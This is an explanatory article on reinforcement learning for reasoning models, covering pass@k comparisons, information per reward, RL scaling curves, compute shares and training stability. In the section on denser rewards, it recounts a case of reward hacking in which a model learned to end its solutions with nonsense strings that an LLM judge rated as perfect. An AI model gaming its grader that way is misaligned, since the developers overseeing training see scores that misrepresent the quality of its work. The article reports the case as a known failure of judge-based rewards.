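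Suppose a base model solves each of ten problems on 2% of its attempts, so its pass@1 is 2%. The chance that it fails a problem 256 times in a row is 0.98²⁵⁶, or about 0.6%, so its pass@256 is about 99%. Suppose that after RL the model solves six of the problems on 90% of its attempts and never solves the other four. Its pass@1 has risen to 54%, but its pass@256 has fallen to 60%.

| | pass@1 | pass@10 | pass@46 | pass@256 |
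|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 2% | 18% | 61% | 99% |
| After RL | 54% | 60% | 60% | 60% |

The base model overtakes the trained one at about 46 attempts. The trained model is the better choice for a user who wants one answer, but the base model is better for someone who has a verifier and can run hundreds of attempts.

In practice, researchers sample n answers to a problem, count the c correct ones, and calculate the chance that a random selection of k contains at least one of them:

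pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n. If one of four answers is correct, three of the six possible pairs contain no correct answer, so pass@2 is 50%.

### The finding that RL narrows what a model can solve

Yue and colleagues, most of them at Tsinghua University, used this measure to compare base models with the same models after RLVR. For mathematics, they took Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion weights and a Llama model with 8 billion. Another team had trained all four with GRPO, rewarding only correctness. Yue and colleagues gave each pair the same prompts, without worked examples, and drew up to 1,024 answers per problem. They also tested models trained for programming and for problems with pictures.

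The results resembled the example with ten problems. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them somewhere between tens and hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a test of quantitative problems, the 32-billion-weight base model led its trained version by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts.

The team's own training run shows the change as it happened. They trained the 7-billion-weight Qwen model on 2,000 olympiad-level problems and tested it both on those and on the 821 held-out ones:

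| GRPO steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | Held-out problems, pass@1 | Held-out problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The losses are much smaller than the gains. On the training problems, the model's score rose 33 points when it had one attempt per problem and fell 3 points when it had 256. But if RL were enabling the model to solve new problems, the score at 256 attempts should have risen, and instead it fell steadily.

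The same pattern appeared on individual problems. On the 2024 AIME, the 7-billion-weight base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. The trained version solved 19, all of which were among those 23. In a check of only two problems, the base model assigned the trained model's answers about the same probability as the more typical of its own answers, which suggests that RL had selected among existing ways of reasoning.

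Yue and colleagues also tested *distillation*, in which a smaller model imitates the written-out solutions of a stronger one. A Qwen model that had imitated DeepSeek-R1 scored above its base model at every number of attempts, which shows that pass@k can detect when training expands what a model can solve. They conclude that RLVR stays within the limits of the base model while imitation can go beyond them. But R1 had acquired much of its own reasoning through RL, so the imitated solutions were partly a product of RL. The comparison leaves open whether the reasoning that was new to the Qwen model had also been new to R1.

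### How training loses variety

A model's *entropy* measures how evenly it spreads its probability over possible next tokens. Two tokens at 50% each give an entropy of 1 bit, while two at 99% and 1% give 0.08 bits. Entropy usually drops early in RLVR and stays low, which researchers call *entropy collapse*. The drop is partly intended, since training should make correct steps more likely, but the model also stops sampling alternatives that it may need on other problems.

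The cause is a feedback loop. Suppose a model solves a type of problem by algebra on 10% of its attempts and by geometry on 1%. More than half of all groups of eight attempts will contain a success by algebra, and fewer than 8% will contain one by geometry, so training strengthens algebra far more often. Since probabilities add up to 1, strengthening one approach takes probability from the others, and geometry soon becomes too rare to appear. The model can then no longer solve any problems that only geometry can solve. This is a milder form of Irpan's second danger. Unlike running upside down, the habit the model settles on works well for most problems, but it also crowds out the alternatives.

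Yue and colleagues tested whether lost entropy fully explains the narrowing. They raised the trained model's *temperature*, a setting that controls how random its choices are, until it had as much entropy as the base model. Its score at many attempts improved slightly but stayed below the base model's, because adding randomness does not restore the particular alternatives that training removed.

Other remedies had mixed effects in their experiments. Drawing 32 answers per question instead of 8 preserved somewhat more variety. A small penalty for drifting from the original model left the score at one attempt about the same but made the score at 128 attempts much worse. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, allows larger probability increases for rare tokens and skips groups of answers that all have the same reward. Of the six algorithms, it scored highest at one attempt on the training problems but lowest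 at 256 attempts on the held-out problems.

### Lucky guesses

The main objection to these results is that pass@k gives credit for guesses. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so someone who picked numbers at random would have a 64% chance of hitting the right one at least once in 1,024 attempts. A base model can guess much better than that, for instance by following a faulty argument to a plausible number.

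Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) proposed a stricter measure, CoT-pass@k, in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*. An attempt counts only if both the final answer and the chain of thought (CoT), the written-out reasoning, are correct. There were far too many solutions for people to read, so the team had an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model judge each one several times. They compared three rules for combining the verdicts, from accepting a solution if any verdict was favorable to requiring that all were.

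They compared the 32-billion-weight Qwen base model with a version trained with DAPO. The base model caught up on ordinary pass@k, as Yue and colleagues had found, but the trained model stayed clearly ahead on the stricter measure for both the 2024 and 2025 AIME, up to 1,024 attempts. The gap was largest on the 2025 problems, which appeared after the base model's training data ends.

On other tests the stricter measure made little difference. The base model also caught up on MATH-500 and on AMC23, another contest, perhaps because the problems were easy or because it had seen them during pretraining. On Minerva the trained model showed no advantage. Wen and colleagues suggest this is because Minerva includes a lot of physics and requires free-form answers, while the model had trained only on mathematics with whole-number answers.

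Yue and colleagues had expected the objection about guessing, so they read some solutions themselves. They looked at the hardest AIME problems that the 7-billion-weight base model had solved, after removing those that were easy to guess. Five of the six clear cases had at least one correct chain of reasoning. The two teams' findings are compatible, because six problems are too few to show how often a base model guesses. The judge in the larger study had learned to reason by imitating a version of DeepSeek-R1, so it may favor thorough solutions in that style over the terser ones that base models write. Wen and colleagues checked some of its verdicts by hand and list their reliance on it as a key limitation.

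Programming is a better test, because a program that passes a full set of tests is almost never a lucky guess. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) added such a comparison to the version of their paper for ICLR, a machine learning conference. AceReason-Nemotron-7B, a model that Nvidia trained with RL, outscored its starting model on most of six versions of the programming test LiveCodeBench, and it kept its lead when the models were given many attempts. A second RL-trained model, Skywork-OR1, also kept its lead, which came entirely from medium and hard problems. But Yue and colleagues had tested two other RL-trained programming models and found the usual narrowing. Guessing cannot explain that difference. The more likely cause is the training, which differed in its problems, length and starting model.

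Wen and colleagues also explain why a reward for the answer alone should improve the reasoning. Let α be the chance that sound reasoning ends in a correct answer, β the chance that flawed reasoning does, and p the share of solutions with sound reasoning. In a large group, the average advantages are

- sound reasoning: (1 − p)(α − β) / σ
- flawed reasoning: −p(α − β) / σ

where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Say that 20% of solutions are sound, that sound ones succeed 90% of the time and that flawed ones succeed 10% of the time. The average reward is 0.26, and σ is about 0.44. Sound reasoning then has an average advantage of about +1.46 and flawed reasoning one of about −0.36. The verifier never reads the reasoning, but training favors sound reasoning anyway, because it earns the reward more often.

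The derivation assumes that α is greater than β, and Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this can fail when a model has a bad habit that happens to yield correct answers. When they repeated the DAPO training, the model learned to answer most of the easier training questions correctly nearly every time, but a substantial share of those correct answers still relied on flawed reasoning. The derivation also does not settle the dispute, because if p is zero, there is no sound reasoning to reinforce. It explains how RL makes good reasoning more common, which Yue and colleagues would accept, but not how RL could produce reasoning that the base model never generates.

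### Evidence that RL can expand a model's range

Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia suspected that earlier experiments had stopped too soon and covered too few subjects. In *ProRL* (2025), they trained a small model of 1.5 billion weights for more than 2,000 steps on a mixture of mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and instruction following. To keep its answers varied, they used a drift penalty and regularly updated the reference model, as DeepSeek had. On some tasks, including some of the puzzles, the trained model succeeded where the starting model had failed no matter how many attempts they allowed. The range of problems the model could solve grew most where the starting model was weakest. On several mathematics tests, where the starting model was already strong, the score with many attempts allowed stayed flat or fell, as Yue and colleagues would have predicted.

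A model may have seen real puzzles and contest problems during pretraining. To avoid this doubt, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) invented their own small systems of algebra in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*. In one of them, each element is three letters, and combining two elements means adding the letters in each position, with A as 0 and a return to A after Z. So A, C, Z combined with B, B, C gives B, D, B. The team used GRPO to train Llama, Qwen and Gemma models on single operations only, then tested them on expressions with two to five operations.

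Before RL, the models failed many of these longer expressions in all 128 attempts. Afterwards, they solved 22.6% of the expressions in this group on at least one attempt in eight, with an average success rate of about 60% on those. This happened because the success rates of the steps multiply. A model that gets each operation right 30% of the time completes five in a row with probability 0.3⁵, or about 0.24%. If practice on single operations raises the rate to 70%, that probability rises to 0.7⁵, or about 17%. The model could therefore learn to solve five-step expressions without ever being rewarded for one, by getting better at steps it could already sometimes do.

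Wang and colleagues call this a new capability because they define a capability by whether a model can solve a problem within a large but limited number of attempts. Whether a capability counts as new therefore depends on the limit. At 0.24% per attempt, a model has a 73% chance of failing 128 times in a row, but it would probably succeed within 1,000 attempts. Yue and colleagues drew that many for some of their tests, so they might have counted the problem as solvable from the start. Llama and Gemma also became noticeably worse at some single operations they had previously mastered, while Qwen lost little.

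When a model fails at a problem and has no easier problems to build up from, a stronger model's solutions can help. Cai and colleagues tested a method with three rounds. In each round, they drew 256 answers per problem to find what the model could not yet solve. They then chose 10 problems that it rarely solved and 10 that were slightly too hard for it, fine-tuned it on a stronger model's solutions to these 20, and continued with ordinary GRPO. Across five models and three mathematics tests, this method raised pass@256 by an average of 9.8 percentage points, while ordinary RLVR on the same models lowered it by 0.5 points.

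That small average combines large changes in both directions. Ordinary RLVR raised one Qwen model's pass@256 on the 2024 AIME from 23.3% to 36.7%, but lowered a Llama model's pass@256 on MATH-500 from 73.6% to 55.4%. So RLVR does not always narrow a model's range, even in an experiment designed to improve on ordinary RLVR.

After training with Cai and colleagues' method, models solved 226 of the 538 cases in which they had originally failed all 256 attempts. But 38 other cases became unsolved, so the total fell only to 350. Some of these changes are probably luck, because a model with a very low success rate may solve a problem in one set of 256 attempts and miss it in the next. The tests also counted only final answers, so the objection about guessing applies here too. The new ideas came from the stronger model and RL made them reliable, so the method is not evidence for RL alone.

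Together, these experiments suggest a narrower version of the old doubt, that RL cannot start improving a model on problems it always fails when nothing it can practice brings it closer to solving them. RL can extend what a model solves when the model can practice the necessary steps separately, or when training is long and varied enough that the model keeps trying different approaches.

### The mathematical proofs of late 2026

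In the last months of 2026, AI systems proved results that mathematicians had sought for decades. In October, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, as OpenAI described in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026). In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis he had found with the company's model, Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). In December, Anthropic published a counterexample by Claude that settles the invariant subspace problem, a question about operators on infinite-dimensional spaces, as the blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras explains in *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (2026).

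No training text contained these proofs, so the systems that found them were not limited to repeating solutions that people had written. This is consistent with Yue and colleagues' argument that RL is limited to what the base model could already produce, because a base model can produce many texts that nobody has written. It might have had a tiny chance of writing a new proof, and RL might only have raised that chance.

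The systems combined RL with a far larger pretrained model than those in the pass@k experiments, long searches and, in some cases, human direction. The proofs do not show how much each contributed. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Alpöge guided the approach to the Riemann hypothesis until, as he put it, Claude outpaced him near the end. Computers also checked the proofs, and a checker lets a system try many approaches and keep the one that works. To isolate the effect of RL, a developer would have to give the base model the same tools, checker and amount of computation, and see whether it ever succeeded.

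Multiplying per-step success rates, as Wang and colleagues do, suggests how such a comparison would turn out for very long arguments. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time completes 1,000 steps without a mistake about once in 23,000 attempts. At 99.9% per step, it succeeds on 37% of attempts. For 10,000 steps, the better model succeeds about once in 22,000 attempts, and the weaker one less than once in 10⁴³. Real systems check their work and revisit mistakes, so their success rates fall more slowly. But the longer the argument, the less it means to say that the base model could already have produced it. Yue and colleagues concede a related point about their own measure, which is that with an astronomical number of attempts, even choosing tokens at random would eventually produce a correct solution.

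## How much a model learns from each attempt

Irpan's first criticism was that deep reinforcement learning wastes experience. His figure of 83 hours to reach human level at Atari came from Rainbow DQN, a 2017 program that combined several improvements to DQN. That is about 18 million frames at 60 frames per second, a large advance over the previous record of 70 million. The original DQN had not reached human level after 200 million frames. Simulated robots took between 100,000 and 10 million steps to learn, even though the program received the exact position and speed of every joint and did not have to interpret images.

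Reasoning models also need a great many attempts. DeepSeek-R1-Zero wrote 5.3 million answers during RL. A student who tried ten contest problems a day for ten years would make about 36,500 attempts, roughly 1/150 as many. The student would also have teachers and textbooks, but the model had already trained on much of the internet. The model needed so many attempts because each reward carries very little information.

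### What a right-or-wrong reward can teach

Information theory measures how much a result tells someone in *bits*. A fair coin toss yields one bit, and a result that was nearly certain in advance yields less. If a model solves a problem with probability p, a reward for right or wrong carries on average at most this many bits:

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

If a model solves a problem 1% of the time, a success provides 6.6 bits of information, while a failure provides only about 0.015 bits because it was expected. Successes are so rare that the average is 0.08 bits per attempt.

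Dwarkesh Patel, host of the Dwarkesh Podcast, compares this in an essay with pretraining, where the text supplies the right answer. Suppose a model must complete "The sky is" and gives "blue" a probability of one in 100,000. In pretraining, the algorithm raises the probability of "blue" at once. Under RL, the model might guess "halcyon", receive no reward, guess another word, and go on like this for something like 100,000 guesses. Seeing an answer to which the model had given probability p is worth −log₂ p bits, so the two methods compare as follows:

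| Chance of the right answer | Bits from a right-or-wrong reward | Attempts needed per bit | Bits from seeing the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10% | 0.47 | 2 | 3.3 |
| 1% | 0.08 | 12 | 6.6 |
| 0.1% | 0.01 | 88 | 10 |
| 0.001% | 0.0002 | 5,500 | 16.6 |

A model therefore learns least from RL when it rarely succeeds, which is when it has the most to learn. Patel argues that a model trained by RL alone would spend most of its training at these low success rates, because each tenfold rise takes about the same amount of computation, whether from 0.001% to 0.01% or from 1% to 10%. Updates are also erratic at low success rates, because most batches contain no successes and then a single lucky answer changes the weights a lot.

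This is why trainers pick problems of middling difficulty. Many teams use problems that the model solves 20% to 80% of the time, where each reward provides at least 0.72 bits. The selection has to change as the model improves. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) tested two filters. One left out questions whose answers had all received the same reward, and the other permanently removed questions that the model already solved at least 90% of the time. Each filter raised the level at which performance eventually plateaued. As Patel notes, self-play adjusts the difficulty automatically, because an opponent of nearly equal strength keeps the chance of winning close to 50%. That helps explain why RL from scratch worked so well in Go.

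### Thousands of tokens for one bit

The model must also write a whole answer for each reward, whereas pretraining corrects it at every token. In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, estimates that each token teaches the model about 3 bits for most of pretraining. The reward for a 10,000-token answer provides at most one bit, or 0.0001 bits per token. A long task for an agent may take a million tokens, which lowers the maximum to a millionth of a bit per token.

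Ord checked his estimate of 3 bits per token against the size of GPT-4. By his rough figures, GPT-4 had a trillion weights and trained on ten trillion tokens, which leaves room to store about 3 bits per token. Later models have trained on far more text for their size. In a 2025 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel calculated that the 70-billion-weight version of Llama 3 could store only about 0.07 bits per token. If that is the better measure of what a model keeps, a model still learns about 700 times as much per token from pretraining as from RL with 10,000-token answers, compared with 30,000 times by Ord's figures.

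Ord calls these figures ceilings because a model may not learn everything available to it. Much of what it reads is also of little use, such as the exact wording of a hasty comment on a discussion board, whereas information about whether it succeeded at a task is nearly always useful.

In that interview with Patel, Karpathy described RL as "sucking supervision through a straw". He mainly objected that the algorithm applies its one bit of feedback to every token, including any wrong turns on the way to the right answer. A person who had solved the problem would review the work and decide which parts had helped. Karpathy called RL terrible but said that what came before was much worse, because a model that only imitates people needs someone to supply the solutions and will not find better ones.

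RL training wastes much of the information available to agents. A failed command may return a page of error messages, which the model can use for the rest of that attempt. But RL adjusts only the probabilities of the tokens the model wrote, so the error messages affect its weights only through the final reward. Patel contrasts this with someone who runs a business for ten years and learns a great deal along the way, hardly any of it from whether the business succeeded or failed.

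### Why a few bits can be enough

It takes little information to select among strategies a model can already use. Choosing one of 1,000 equally likely strategies takes about 10 bits, and choosing one of a million takes about 20. Describing a new strategy from scratch could take far more.

*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) provides some direct evidence of such selection. It compared the strategies that a 14-billion-weight Qwen model used before and after RL on mathematics, using 16 answers from each version to each of 240 questions. The average number of different strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. On one programming question, the base model used three approaches, and after RL all 16 answers used the same one of those three. If the three had been equally common, choosing one would take only 1.6 bits. However, 12.7% of the trained model's answers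 used a strategy that appeared in none of the base model's 16 answers to the same question, though 16 answers are too few to show that the base model never used it.

Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret*, a 2025 article by John Schulman and colleagues, tests how much RL needs to change in a model. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the original weights and trains a small set of additional ones. The smallest version adds about 3 million weights to a Llama model with 8 billion, or 0.04%. The team trained this model on about 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 attempts at each, so the rewards contained at most 320,000 bits. Training only the added weights worked as well as training all 8 billion. When the team trained models to imitate text instead, small sets of added weights fell behind as they reached their capacity.

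The result held for a Qwen model on a larger and harder set of problems. Whether trained with LoRA's small additions or in full, the model learned to write longer answers, check its work and go back over earlier steps. By the same count, R1-Zero's RL supplied at most 5.3 million bits in total, about two thirds of a megabyte. Thinking Machines Lab predicts that LoRA could reproduce R1-Zero.

This fits the idea that RL mostly redirects abilities the model gained in pretraining. The model may still have learned more than 320,000 bits, because 3 million weights can store considerably more. RL also remains just as wasteful, since the model still had to write all of those answers.

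Developers can also make the reward more informative by giving partial credit, estimating whether an unfinished answer will succeed, or scoring each step separately. Ord doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful bits from a finer score. Scoring individual steps requires a judge, usually another language model, and Karpathy warns that the model being trained soon learns to produce answers that the judge wrongly rates highly. In one case he recalled, the reward suddenly jumped to its maximum because the model had begun ending its solutions with strings like "dhdhdhdh", and the judge rated those solutions as perfect. Training a model to imitate a stronger model's solutions gives the densest signal, with a correction at every token, but it only works if a stronger model is available.

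### What more training buys

Since each attempt teaches so little, progress depends on making more of them. Khatri and colleagues, a team from Meta and several universities, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is an hour's work by one graphics chip) to find out how far this helps. They trained mainly a model with 8 billion weights on mathematics problems, and every 100 steps they tested it on 1,000 problems they had set aside. The success rate R followed an S-shaped curve:

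R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)ᴮ)

C is the computation spent on RL so far, R₀ the success rate at the start, and A the ceiling that the curve approaches. C_mid is the amount of computation at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. Suppose the model starts at 30%, the ceiling is 65%, C_mid is 5,000 GPU-hours and B is 1.7:

| GPU-hours of RL | Success rate |
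|---|---|
| 5,000 | 47.5% |
| 10,000 | 56.8% |
| 20,000 | 62.0% |
| 50,000 | 64.3% |
| 100,000 | 64.8% |

Doubling the computation from 5,000 hours adds 9 points, but doubling it from 50,000 adds half a point.

The team used the curve to forecast their largest run, which lasted 100,000 GPU-hours. The curve predicted a ceiling of 64.5% when fitted to the first 50,000 hours, excluding the earliest 1,500, and 65.5% when fitted to the whole run. Three repeats of a smaller run had suggested a margin of error of about 2 points either way, so the forecast was accurate. The choice of curve mattered, because the power law that researchers normally use for pretraining predicted a ceiling of 100% from the same data.

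The ceiling depends on the model and the training method. Llama 4 Scout, a larger model, overtook the 8-billion-weight model using a sixth of the RL computation. Allowing answers of 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 slowed learning at first but raised the final level. Several popular methods leveled off lower than ScaleRL, the team's own method, and some methods that looked better early on ended up worse.

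This was a forecast over a single doubling, on problems of the same kind as the training problems. Cheng and colleagues attempted a harder forecast. They fitted curves to the first 200 steps of their training runs, continued the runs to step 350, which nearly doubled the computation, and tested the models on several subjects. The forecasts worked well for mathematics but were less reliable for programming and planning. A simpler formula, in which every tenfold increase in computation adds the same number of points, fitted the first 200 steps about as well as the S-curve. After step 200, the model trained only on mathematics stayed close to the simpler formula, while the one also trained on programming began to level off. Early results therefore may not be enough to tell how near the ceiling is.

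Better pretraining also makes RL more productive. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, studied this in chess, where small models take little compute to train and a program can check every move. They pretrained models of 5 million to 1 billion weights on records of human games, then trained them on puzzles with GRPO, rewarding them only if every move was right. The better a model predicted human games after pretraining, the better it played after a given amount of RL. Models pretrained on more games also gained more from each tenfold increase in RL. A language model with a billion weights, pretrained mostly on mathematical text, showed the same pattern. These results are consistent with the figures for bits, since a model that succeeds more often learns more from each attempt, at least until it succeeds about half the time.

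RL training appears to give poor returns compared with letting a trained model think for longer. Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* compares the two using charts that OpenAI published with o1. Using 100 times more computation for RL raised the AIME score from about 33% to 66%, while using 100 times more for answering raised it from about 20% to 80%. At that rate, RL would need 10,000 times more computation to match the second gain. A later chart for o3 is consistent with this, showing a rise from 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase in RL computation.

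*How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, replies that a few points on a company's charts are weak evidence and that better algorithms can change the slope. In Khatri and colleagues' comparison, ScaleRL improved more than twice as steeply as GRPO. Epoch AI also estimates that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls by a factor of very roughly 5 to 10 each year. But it agrees with Ord that when a model can solve a problem by thinking longer, that is often the cheaper way to improve its answers.

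### RL's share of training compute

At first, developers could greatly increase the computation they used for RL without adding much to the total, because they had used so little before. Khatri and colleagues put R1-Zero's RL at 3.75% of the computation for pretraining. They also report that OpenAI used more than ten times as much RL computation for o3 as for o1. Ord gives a hypothetical example in which RL added 1% to the computation used to pretrain o1, so ten times as much RL would have added only 10%.

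The share then rose quickly. According to SemiAnalysis, a chip and AI research firm, OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, so its gains over 18 months came from further training alone. A chart that xAI showed at the launch of Grok 4 in July 2025 suggests that the model's RL used about as much computation as its pretraining. Digital Applied's *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026) reports that Cursor, which makes programming software, disclosed using more computation on RL for its coding model Composer 1.5 than had gone into pretraining the base model.

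These are the best public figures, but they cover only a few models. They also depend on whether one counts GPU-hours or arithmetic operations. RL spends much of its time generating text, which uses chips less efficiently. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* assumes that chips reach 5% to 20% of their peak speed in RL, compared with 15% to 35% in pretraining. If the figures were 10% and 30%, a developer that split its GPU-hours equally between RL and pretraining would do only a quarter of the arithmetic in RL.

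Two studies from 2026 estimate the best share of a training budget to give RL. Using their chess results, Shen and colleagues found that this share rose with the budget, from about 20% for a model of 50 million weights to 28% for one of 680 million. *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026), which also accounts for supervised fine-tuning, finds that RL's best share first rises with the budget and then falls. In both studies, pretraining gets the largest share. Developers who reuse a base model have a reason to depart from these splits, because the pretraining is already done and they decide only how much RL to add.

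Developers also have to decide how to divide a given amount of RL compute. Wilhelm (2026), in *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?*, points out that a larger model uses more computation per token, so the same amount of compute allows fewer attempts or updates. A developer may get better results by training a smaller model on more attempts, or by using a better grader.

Once RL costs as much as pretraining, a tenfold increase in RL multiplies the total training cost by 5.5. Ord therefore predicted in November 2025 that after one or two more tenfold increases, RL could no longer be scaled up cheaply. Models have improved greatly since then, as the mathematical proofs of late 2026 show. But developers have not published how much of this improvement came from additional RL, so we can't use it to judge whether he was right about the cost.

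### Why developers can afford the waste

Irpan had acknowledged that inefficiency matters little where experience is easy to generate, as it turned out to be with text. Each of R1-Zero's answers cost less than 4 cents and took about 70 seconds of one chip's time, and hundreds of chips could work at once. One robot making an attempt every minute would need ten years to make 5.3 million attempts, not counting repairs.

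Reasoning models learned more from each attempt than the Atari programs did, because after pretraining they both succeeded and failed often enough for the rewards to be informative. Even so, the method would have been impractical if each answer had required an hour of laboratory work.

Agents' attempts are becoming longer and more expensive. If R1-Zero's answers averaged 10,000 tokens, then at the same price per token, a million-token attempt would cost about $4, and 5.3 million attempts would cost about $20 million. A large developer can pay that, and cheaper chips will lower the cost. Cheaper chips help less when the environment is slow, as when an agent must wait for a large program's tests to run or for people to reply. If each attempt at a project takes a month, the developer must wait a month to get at most one bit of information from a right-or-wrong reward.

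## Stability, reproducibility and simpler rivals

Millions of attempts are worthwhile only if the training run is likely to work, and in 2018 a run could fail for no visible reason. Three of Irpan's ten runs on the pendulum task failed after he had fixed every bug, even though the task had only three input numbers, one action and a generous shaped reward. He wrote that a 30% failure rate counted as working. Reproducing the algorithm took him six weeks instead of the expected two or three, partly because he could not tell a bug from bad luck.

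Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, measured how much deep RL results depended on details that papers often left out. They trained a simulated two-legged runner ten times with identical settings, changing only the *random seed*, the number that determines a program's random choices. When they split the ten runs into two groups of five, the groups' average learning curves differed significantly (p = 0.0016), even though both groups used the same algorithm. Three public implementations of this algorithm, run with the same settings, scored 1,939, 834 and 205. Another algorithm failed to learn when they multiplied every reward by a very small constant, although this does not change which behavior is best. *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018) adds that all the deep RL papers Henderson's team reviewed, including their own, had used five seeds or fewer.

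Developers of reasoning models have largely learned to keep their training runs stable, but much of the published research on them has repeated the mistakes that Henderson's team described.

### Why fewer runs fail

DeepSeek-R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps without collapsing, and Khatri and colleagues could predict the second half of a long run from the first. In his 2026 lecture, Lambert calls stability "much more tractable" than before. He still considers it a major research problem, but thinks the tools and recipes are now good enough for widespread use.

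Pretraining probably explains much of this stability. Irpan had attributed the differences between runs to early luck, which matters much less when training starts from a base model. If R1-Zero's training questions were about as hard as the AIME, about 80 of its first 512 answers would have been correct. Lambert adds that replacing groups of answers that all received the same reward makes training very stable.

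Many of the remaining failures come from the software. Developers usually generate answers with one program, built for speed, and calculate the weight updates with another. Both programs use the same weights and should give each token the same probability, but they round numbers differently, so the training algorithm adjusts one policy using answers from a slightly different one.

Small differences matter because an answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If one program's probability for every token were 0.1% higher than the other's, its probability for a 10,000-token answer would be about 22,000 times higher. Errors of that size in random directions would mostly cancel out, leaving a difference of about 10%.

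The Chinese company MiniMax had this problem with its M1 model. According to *MiniMax-M1* (2025), the mismatch stopped the reward from rising, and the correlation between the two programs' token probabilities was only about 0.9. The team checked the model layer by layer and traced most of the error to the output layer. Calculating that layer with 32-bit numbers raised the correlation to about 0.99, and the reward began to rise.

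This repair does not work for every model. Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16*, report that other teams' runs collapsed despite it. They blame BF16, the 16-bit number format that most developers use. The next number BF16 can represent after 1 is about 1.008, compared with about 1.001 in the older FP16 format. BF16 gives up this precision to cover a much wider range of numbers, which helps in pretraining but matters less afterwards. Switching to FP16 took a few lines of code and made training more stable with several algorithms and model families, so some of RL's apparent instability was rounding error. Even so, Qi and colleagues describe RL on language models as "notoriously sensitive to hyperparameters", the settings that developers choose before training.

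MiniMax also had trouble with such settings. Most of M1's gradients, the numbers that determine each weight update, were smaller than 10⁻¹⁴. A common training library adds a constant to its calculations to avoid dividing by zero, and the default value of 10⁻⁸ was far larger than these gradients. Training could fail with the library's default settings, so the team reduced the constant to 10⁻¹⁵. The model also sometimes repeated itself endlessly, which threatened to destabilize training. The team therefore cut off any answer in which 3,000 tokens in a row each had a probability above 99%.

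Old samples cause a different problem. MiniMax made 16 updates from each batch of answers, so by the last update the model had moved away from the version that wrote them. This most affected words such as "wait", "however" and "recheck". They were rare in the base model, so their probabilities rose quickly, reached GRPO's limit after the first update and stopped contributing to later ones. The model was therefore slow to learn to reconsider its work. MiniMax wrote a new algorithm, CISPO, that limits each token's influence without dropping any tokens. On a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, CISPO matched DAPO's performance in half as many steps. Old samples are especially hard to avoid when training agents, since generation often continues during updates.

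### Collapse in agents

Training is less reliable when a model must act over several turns. In *RAGEN*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a Qwen model with half a billion weights on three small tasks: choosing between two gambles, pushing boxes around a grid, and crossing a slippery frozen lake. Performance often improved at first and then collapsed. In the gambling task, the model initially gave varied reasons for its choices but later repeated the same phrases whatever happened. The team calls this the *echo trap*. Phrases that happen to precede a reward become more and more common, through the same kind of feedback loop that causes entropy collapse.

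In one run on the frozen lake, an early sign of collapse appeared around step 40, when the rewards for attempts from the same starting position became nearly identical. The average reward did not collapse until step 90. Training on only the 75% of starting positions whose rewards varied most delayed the collapse from step 100 to step 140, and training on only the top 50% prevented it for the rest of the run. A larger model trained on a simulated shopping site did not collapse at all. The team attributes this to its relevant knowledge from pretraining and its high initial success rate, which again suggests that a capable initial model stabilizes RL.

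A year later, the same group's *RAGEN-2* (Wang, Gui and colleagues, 2026) described *template collapse*, in which an agent's reasoning still varies from one attempt to the next but no longer depends on the task. Entropy stays high, so the usual warning signs don't appear and training looks healthy. To detect the problem, the team takes a piece of the model's reasoning and calculates which of 64 prompts most likely produced it. If the reasoning has become a template, this method identifies the correct prompt only about one time in 64.

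The cause is a weak reward signal. When all attempts at a task earn nearly the same reward, the reward barely affects the weights, but the penalties that keep the model varied and close to its starting point still apply. These penalties push the model the same way whatever the task, and over many updates they erase the differences in its reasoning. Training on the prompts with the most varied rewards helped here as well. Most of these experiments used small models, and the success of commercial agents shows that developers can avoid collapse at larger scale. But instability is still a practical problem for agents, though mostly no longer for mathematics.

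### What a 30-question test can show

Whether readers can trust published results is a separate matter. Many papers on reasoning models rely on the AIME, which has 30 questions a year, so one question moves the score by 1/30, or 3.3 percentage points. If a model has a 30% chance on every question, its score on a single run has a standard deviation of

√(0.3 × 0.7 / 30) ≈ 8.4 percentage points

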